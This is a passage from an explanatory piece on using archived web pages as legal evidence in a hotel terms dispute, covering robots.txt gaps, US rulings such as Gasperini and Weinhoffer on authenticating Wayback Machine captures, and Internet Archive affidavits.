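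None of the surveys covers hotels or shops. If the hotel's terms page has no captures after 2025, the investigator can look for an archived copy of the site's robots.txt file. A new rule against archive crawlers would explain the gap, and the hotel couldn't then cite the missing captures as evidence that the terms never existed.

### What courts ask for

American courts have accepted Wayback Machine captures, but usually want someone to vouch for their authenticity. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York approved the use of screenshots from the archive. The Internet Archive's office manager had explained to the jury how the archive captures and stores pages, and had compared the screenshots with the archive's own copies.

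*Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022) is closer to the hotel dispute because it concerned the terms of an online auction. The trial judge had taken judicial notice of an archived page with those terms, which means accepting it as fact without a witness. The federal appeals court in New Orleans held that this was wrong because people can reasonably question the accuracy of a private archive.

A customer who wants to use the terms page in such a court should therefore ask the Internet Archive for an affidavit, a sworn written statement about the capture, unless the hotel agrees that the copy is genuine. Other courts may apply different rules. In its standard affidavit, the Internet Archive states that the capture date applies to the HTML file and that linked images may have a different date. If a script supplied the hotel's terms, the customer also needs the capture record of the file that contained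 them.
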